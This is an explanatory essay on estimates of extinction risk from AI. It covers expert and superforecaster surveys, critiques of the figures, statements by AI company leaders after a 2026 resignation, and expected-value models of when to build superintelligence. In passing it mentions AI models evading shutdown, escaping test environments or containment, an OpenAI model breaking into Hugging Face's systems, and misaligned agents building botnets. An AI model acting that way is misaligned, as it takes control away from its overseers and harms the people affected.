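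These results shouldn't be counted as 241 more independent estimates of 10%, because the models learned from largely the same human writing, including published polls of experts. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and could convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Adjusting one's own p(doom) towards a chatbot's therefore risks the same double counting as adjusting it towards Hinton's.

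### Why experts and superforecasters differ

The lowest figures come from superforecasters. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Individual answers still ranged from less than one in a million to 37% after excluding the highest and lowest 5% and seven people who said exactly zero.

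To find out why, the institute then brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups discussed the question at length and came to understand each other's arguments fairly well, but neither changed its estimate much.

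They also looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was therefore about things that a few years of news wouldn't settle. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before predicting its end. The concerned participants thought that creating something smarter than humans was dangerous by default.

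The two groups gave much closer estimates when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement is thus about how soon a disaster might happen and which outcomes count as one, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

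### What drives the spread

Five of the results above come from the same question or one very close to it.

| Who answered | When | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | up to 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |
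| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | 10% | 10.2% |

The human medians differ by a factor of ten. The Harvard wording and the passage of time account for some of this, but the largest cause is probably who took part. Selection affects the researchers too, though it is less clear in which direction. Most people who think a technology may end the world don't go into it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the technology's potential. The staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample because those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that those in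 universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those in the companies. A sample with more company staff might therefore give a higher median.

Nine in ten of the researchers invited never replied, which could have skewed the results. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. Their true share would then be about 26%, still a quarter of the field, rather than the 51% the survey found. So strong an effect seems unlikely, because the survey's title mentions only progress in AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that various misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Nonresponse is a slightly worse problem for her critics. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who began their survey, and only 5.3% of those invited finished it.

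People who decline to give a number are easy to overlook because a median can't include them. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university said 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, which may be the most reasonable view.

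Survey respondents also may not know the arguments about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. This weakens the case for deferring to AI researchers in general, but it doesn't by itself justify deferring to safety specialists, who know the arguments best partly because they found them convincing.

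The wording of a question can affect survey results as much as the selection of respondents. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be automated. The questions sound nearly equivalent, but in December 2024 respondents gave even odds of the first happening by 2042 and the second by 2098. Because a change in wording can move a forecast by 56 years, a five-point difference between two risk surveys means very little.

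Definitions differ between surveys too. In June 2026 the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the figure is not directly comparable to Hubinger's estimate, although it sounds like the same estimate with half the time limit.

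### Are the numbers worth anything?

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known critique of these figures, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but no such theory covers AI. The third is personal judgment, which we trust when someone has a record of being right, but nobody can have such a record on human extinction.

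A good record on other questions doesn't fully make up for this, because it tells us little about how someone handles very small probabilities. The Brier score, often used to grade forecasters, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.01% scores practically zero, so a hundredfold disagreement about the danger changes the score by only about 0.0001. Saying 70% instead of 71% about an ordinary event that does happen adds 0.0059 to the score, or 59 times as much. A person could therefore exaggerate every remote danger a hundredfold and still score well enough to be a superforecaster.

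This argument is strongest against very low estimates and estimates given to decimal places. It is weaker against an estimate of 30%, because habitual errors of that size on ordinary questions would show up quickly. But it gives reason not to treat the superforecasters' 0.38% as the sober answer merely because they are superforecasters.

Their record on AI gives further reason for caution. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But across the tournament's short-term questions as a whole, the institute found no link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they expected.

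Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. She told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, which is what separates them from religious arguments. Many of the claims behind a 10% estimate can be tested, such as whether models deceive their overseers or break out of test environments, although ten quiet years would not refute the estimate itself. A forecaster who refused to revise after such tests would deserve her criticism.

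In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the consequences of AI were radically uncertain and that we should go ahead anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He argued that if astronomers spotted an enormous alien spaceship heading for Earth, we would have no reference class or theory for it, but we would not conclude that it was harmless.

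Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but it also gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 10% over 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor did not argue that uncertainty implies safety. They recommended policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and objected to using made-up probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions.

Their advice is workable for a government, which can choose some measures that are useful whether the risk is high or low. An engineer deciding whether to keep building a more powerful model has no option that is good on every estimate of the risk. She has to make a judgment even if she won't put a number on it, though she can admit that it isn't a measurement.

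### What a 10% figure can be used for

Putting a survey's median risk estimate into an expected-value formula can't settle whether to build superintelligence, even if everyone agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be, because researchers' estimates vary too much. If success is again worth 100 and catastrophe −500, the expected value of building is 94 at a 1% risk and −50 at a 25% risk. A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or lower, and another quarter put it at 25% or higher. The expected value falls to zero at a risk of about 17%, which is well within the range of ordinary expert opinion.

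The estimates are more useful when most of them are far from the threshold they are being compared with. Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the researchers behind the Queensland study, observed that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10% risk as intolerable. They would also reject a 1% risk. Three quarters of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or more, so by this standard it hardly matters which of those estimates is right. A reader of Hanania's essay made the same point about policy, arguing that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

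Few surveys measure both how large respondents think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes one that did. It reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to continue pursuing AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

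Low estimates need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists presumably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Using their low estimates to argue against regulation would remove the reason the estimates are low. Similarly, if outsiders say 5% because they trust a company's safety team, that figure gives the team no reason to relax.

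Hardly any of these surveys asked how much the risk depends on what people do. The University of Queensland study came closest by asking experts to judge 24 kinds of risk twice, once assuming no action over the next five years and once assuming pragmatic precautions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in the study's broad sense, without action, and 5 with precautions. These estimates are opinions with the same weaknesses as the others, but they concern something that the people building AI can change.

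## What AI builders have said about the risk

Surveys are anonymous, so they can't show what the people who run the largest AI companies think. Most of those people have given some answer in public, usually because a podcaster or journalist asked. The table lists the best-known answers by date, with each person's role at the time.

| Speaker | Date | Answer | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
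| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | No outcome or date given |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ending humanity |
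| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | June 2024 | 0% | No outcome or date given |
| Emad Mostaque, co-founder and former head of Stability AI | December 2024 | 50% | AI wiping everyone out, over an undefined period |
| Ben Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | An existential or extremely bad outcome |
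| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | October 2025 | Above zero | A risk "big enough to take seriously" |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

Hubinger is the only one who gave both a clear outcome and a deadline in years. His figure is lower than Amodei's 25% but more alarming, because it covers only human extinction within the next ten years. In 2023 Amodei added together failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or governments, and conflicts that AI might set off. The two men may not disagree. Someone who put extinction within a decade at 12% and every other civilisational disaster at 13% could answer 12% to Hubinger's question and 25% to Amodei's.

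Legg's answer assumes that something like human-level AI already exists, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave it a year after co-founding DeepMind and almost three years before Google bought the company, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. At least one popular list of p(doom) figures misdates it to 2025, apparently because that is when somebody looked up the page.

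Altman and Hassabis have avoided percentages, but in May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in Salon, 2023). Salon's writer objected that such statements distract from harm the companies have already done. Signing implies that they consider the risk more than negligible, but a person could sign whether they put it at 1% or 50%. Altman was blunter in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* quotes him as saying that AI would "probably lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been joking, and he has not repeated anything close to "probably" in the later statements.

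LeCun said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. He bases this on his view that today's language models won't reach human-level intelligence and that engineers can design safe successors. Andreessen put the risk at zero, but he presumably meant that it is too small to bother with, because under the rules of probability no evidence can ever raise an estimate of exactly zero.

### Misquoted figures

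People have credited Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, with a p(doom) of 10% since the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed him in June 2025. The transcript on Fridman's website shows that 10% was Fridman's own figure and that Pichai gave no number. Pichai called the underlying risk pretty high but said he was optimistic because he trusted humanity to rise to the challenge. A single percentage would not have shown his distinction between the danger itself and the danger that remains after people respond to it.

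Hubinger's figure was misreported more seriously. He wrote ">10%", but Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman misread the sign and reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN story that local stations republished, that he put the chance under 10%.

Other comparisons quote the figures correctly but misinterpret them. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) noted that researchers in a 2022 survey had put the risk from losing control of AI at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. But the survey question also counted disempowerment and set no ten-year limit, so its estimate is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's.

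### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

In the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints, he says many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but that they race anyway because they don't trust anyone else to get there first. He also says executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He is hopeful that American laboratories could agree on a slower pace, but thinks preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models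 more capable.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking the work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried that people under pressure to race would later cut corners or skip steps in the oversight process. He also thought people inside the company were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China.

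Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the former Anthropic researcher had produced no emails or screenshots and named no project that regulators could shut down. That is a reasonable complaint about a whistleblower, and without such evidence his charge of irresponsibility is hard to check. His claim about what his colleagues believe was easier to check, because they could answer for themselves.

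### How the laboratories answered

Hubinger answered first. He gave his own figure of 10%, confirmed that people at Anthropic do believe AI could kill all humans, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The 10% got most of the attention, but his statement about the lack of a plan is better evidence because it describes the present state of work he helps to lead, while the percentage is a guess about the future. In a follow-up post, he rated the risk from present models as low and added that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to the follow-up post.

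Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. Nolan reported that Marks gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the reasons companies keep building. Marks also said that researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them. Lichtenberg reported that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

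Two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. After the thread, he called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote that they too thought the laboratories should slow down, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

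Paul Christiano, who in 2023 put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 46%, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop".

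Paddo argues that these replies, more than the message itself, explain why Coxon's post reached 169 million views when Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million. Companies had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time senior people confirmed the story. Public anger about data centres and the summer's hacking incidents probably also helped. Lichtenberg adds that repetition alone can make a belief seem more plausible, so the size of the audience is no evidence for the claim. This caution applies less to Marks and Hubinger, who said the beliefs they were reporting were already common inside the company.

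### Amodei stops giving a number

On 12 September Amodei published an essay on slowing down, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also said that Coxon had been criticising the industry's speed and "wasn't calling out" Anthropic. That is a generous reading, because Coxon wrote in a thread that neither company was acting responsibly.

In the same interview, which Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes at length, Amodei explained why he no longer liked figures such as 10%. He called them unconditional probabilities and said he used to talk that way because it was easy. In his view, a single figure makes the outcome sound random, when it depends on the path the industry takes. If the industry takes the right path, the chance of something going wrong is very low, and if it takes the wrong one, the chance could be higher than 10%. He repeated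 the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejecting the idea of a fixed, random probability of disaster because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do.

The conditional figures are more useful than the single one, but they don't replace it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. If the industry has a 79% chance of taking the right path, the overall risk is

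0.79 × 2% + 0.21 × 40% ≈ 10%.

If the two paths are equally likely, the overall risk is 21%. How worried people should be depends on how likely the industry is to behave well, and the head of a leading company is better placed than almost anyone to estimate that. Amodei told CNN only that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". His distinction between the two paths also doesn't fully answer Coxon's charge of gambling. Amodei can steer Anthropic, but if the good path requires every leading company to cooperate, he is still betting that the others will.

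He has been more specific about the near future. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. These statements are vague about probability, but people can check the first against events much sooner than a p(doom) estimate.

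Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, and that companies and then governments agree on limits to the pace. Altman promised to admit such evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk replied, "Dario is right". Paddo complains that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite response, because Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban and Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. "Opposite" is too strong, since both wanted slower progress. They differ over who decides how much to slow down, and under Amodei's first step the companies would still decide.

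### Are the warnings marketing?

People who call these statements marketing may mean that the speakers don't believe them, or that the speakers believe them and also profit from making them. There is fairly good evidence against the first claim. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation there. He still held equity in OpenAI, but talk of a temporary ban on improving models would be unlikely to raise its price.

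The thread was not spontaneous. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before it appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, interprets the same facts as ordinary media coordination by someone who did not know how far the story would spread. He believes Coxon is sincere. Nothing in these reports shows that Anthropic took part.

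Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so their sincerity is harder to establish than Coxon's. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a share offering that it aimed to hold in mid-October. It might have liked investors to hear that its product is immensely powerful, but it is much harder to see why it would want them to hear from its head of alignment science that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic directed reporters to his more reassuring post, which looks like an attempt to limit the damage.

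Several of the warnings also predate the businesses they are said to advertise. Altman made his remark about the end of the world months before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper deals mainly with accidents in AI systems and contains little about extinction, so it shows that he was interested in safety early but not that he already put the risk at 25%. Legg had already founded DeepMind when he gave his range, but the company was tiny and had nothing to sell to the public.

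The second version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Quartz described Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI risks as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse him of hype and of regulatory capture, or using regulation to protect his own company from competition. Some of his proposals would plausibly have that effect. A rich company can host a permanent team of evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and legal permission for leading companies to agree on a pace would also let them limit competition with one another. Someone could want all of these rules out of sincere fear of extinction or only out of fear of competitors, so the rules have to be judged by what they would do rather than by Amodei's motives.

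Some of the harshest critics don't think the AI companies' staff are lying. Newport argues that the companies are acting against their own market interest because of an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. Lambert describes people at the laboratories, especially Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgment. He says many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right, but this doesn't make their next forecast right. He expects AI to speed up AI research much less than they expect. A reader replied that the Hugging Face attack had shown a substantial risk of losing control even without recursive self-improvement. If the builders are wrong about the danger, they are more likely to be making an honest mistake of the kind Lambert describes than running a sales campaign.

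### Role and figure

Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they tend to be. The public record doesn't settle whether this is true. At Anthropic, Amodei has given 25%, Hubinger more than 10%, and Mann, a co-founder who outranks Hubinger, 0–10%, but each estimate is for a different outcome. If Coxon is right that senior people tone down what they say to the press, their public estimates will be too low.

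People who have left the companies often give higher figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said 70–80% in April 2025, and David Duvenaud, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, said 85% in the same month. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said 50% if someone builds superintelligence. The most worried employees may be the most likely to leave. People who have left can also speak more freely, which is the reason Hinton gave for leaving Google in 2023. But worried employees don't always stop building AI. Leike gave a range of 10–90% while he was at OpenAI, resigned in protest the next year and went to work at Anthropic.

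Financial interest explains little of the spread in estimates. LeCun, Andreessen, Musk and Amodei all had money or careers that depended on AI's success, and their estimates range from zero to 25%. Anthropic's leaders may say more about catastrophe partly because the company's founders were OpenAI employees who had left over safety. That would reflect who chose the company and wouldn't show that working there makes anyone more afraid.

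A dozen famous people who agreed to be interviewed are a poor sample of the industry. The broadest evidence about its staff is a letter of July 2026, in which employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Between 1,100 and almost 1,400 people signed it, depending on the count, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter shows that the wish for a slower pace extends well beyond the few who speak publicly. But it included no probability estimates, so it can't show how many signatories share Hubinger's.

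## The argument that the benefits outweigh the risk

Someone who thinks AI has a large chance of killing everyone can still favour building it if she expects enough good to come from success. Call the probability of catastrophe p. Let B be what the world gains if things go well and C what it loses if they don't, both compared with never building superintelligence. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when (1 − p) × B > p × C, or

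p < B / (B + C).

If the possible gain and loss are equally large, a builder should build at any risk below 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, she should refuse above 10%. People disagree about what to count as a gain or a loss, and serious attempts to work that out have put the highest acceptable risk at levels ranging from a tiny fraction of 1% to well over 90%.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation

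The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives one of the highest limits, 97%, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper shocked many of his readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to make people take extinction by AI seriously. *Optimal Timing* adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. In practice, Bostrom counts people alive today and measures what they could gain or lose in years of life.

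The average person alive now has about 40 years left. Suppose that a well-aligned superintelligence develops medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

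(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. In terms of the formula above, people risk 40 years to gain another 1,360, and 1,360/1,400 is 97%.

Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The patient may die during the operation, but without it he will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes.

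Most of the 97% comes from the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would raise life expectancy when (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the limit would be one third. That is still higher than the 10–25% that most worried builders give, so the argument doesn't need near-immortality to reach their conclusion. It does need a large gain in years, or in how good those years are. The general condition is

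x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the limit in the 20-year case would rise from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case it would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

The limit also varies from person to person. Suppose again that success adds 20 years. Someone with 5 years left should accept any risk below 80%, while a child with 75 years left should refuse anything above 21%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst-off would move faster than one that treats everyone's interests equally.

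Most people are more cautious with their lives than this, and few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this caution with a curve on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, with its shape taken from studies of how people value length of life. A person on his middle curve would want about a 60% chance of winning to accept that bet. For the choice between 40 years and 1,400, the curve lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93%, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss.

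### Waiting for a safer launch

Instead of launching now or never, a developer could wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model of delay, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, so a system with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress has a 45% risk after a year and about 40% after two. Meanwhile, people keep dying of other causes and miss the long life that success would have given them.

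The best moment to launch comes when those two effects balance. Writing r for −ln(1 − g), the continuous version of the yearly fall in risk, his equations say to launch as soon as the remaining risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

He also considers people who value distant years less than near ones. At a discount rate ρ of 3%, a year of life ten years from now counts for about three quarters as much as one today. Discounting adds ρ to the denominator of the fraction, which lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait. His formulas give the following waits.

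| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 29 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| 10% | None | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 7.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The case for a long wait is strongest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very slow work reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait, and very fast work is soon finished. Discounting can also favor a shorter wait, since an impatient person would want life after superintelligence to begin sooner if it would be much better than life now.

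The waits are short partly because, in the model, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still high. With 10% yearly progress and no discounting, it comes when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies. With 5% progress, that chance is 32%.

The delays Bostrom calculates are also too short because his model overstates ordinary deaths in the near term. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, since most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. For a short delay, the model therefore overstates deaths more than threefold. With the actual death rate, 10% yearly progress and a starting risk of 10%, the optimal choice under his equations changes from launching at once to waiting nearly five years and launching at a risk of 6%. That correction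 should matter a good deal to a builder who puts the risk at 10%, although 6% is still an enormous risk.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant pace. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it in confinement, examine how it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

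If he is right, a year of delay improves safety the most just after AGI arrives and before it is widely deployed. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get to AGI quickly, then be ready to pause before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In several, even speeding up the work before AGI is worthwhile, to sooner reach the period when safety work is most productive.

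In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The average risk is therefore 40% at the first test. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, which a launch date fixed in advance wouldn't allow. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

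The plan also depends on containing AGI once it is built. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was well short of AGI. If a finished AGI escaped in the same way, there would be no pause between building it and deploying it, and the rush to build it would have left less time to prepare. Using an AGI to help with safety research carries some of this danger too, because the developer has to trust the system before knowing whether it is trustworthy.

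Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers, pushing it into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he thinks best.

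### When the gain is wealth

AI might also make people very rich. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction that would justify, and a journal published the paper the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. Jones describes this with a standard utility function, which gives the value of a year of life to someone who consumes an amount c:

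u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Jones scales consumption so that the average American today consumes 1, and he gives being dead a value of zero. The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses value. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they consume in a year, judging by what they pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones sets ū to match that figure.

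With γ = 2, the function becomes 7 − 1/c. An average American today gets 6, and someone with infinite wealth would get 7. Extinction would take away 6 and infinite wealth would add only 1, so by the formula at the start of this section nobody should accept a risk above 1/7, or 14%. Jones's own limit for this case is about 7%, because incomes would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which gives people more to lose.

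In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to further growth, so at some point they should switch the AI off. With γ = 1, they should run it for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk is one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch it on with either value of γ.

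Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked a similar question about a benevolent planner who chooses for all humanity. In the April 2026 version, AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in their model with a 3% discount rate, and in a second model by Jones.

| γ | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: infinite wealth at once | Jones: 10% growth, death rate halved | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
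|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, which gives the 0.28% figure (misprinted in one passage as 0.0028%). Taken at face value, that figure would rule out building for nearly everyone who has publicly given a p(doom), except optimists such as LeCun.

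The figure is much less robust than it looks, because it also depends on their assumption about how poor a person must be for life to be no better than death. Their results imply that this point is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption. With γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas the American evidence that Jones uses suggests six. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else in their model stays the same, the acceptable risk is about 16%. It still falls sharply as γ rises, but not necessarily to a fraction of a percent.

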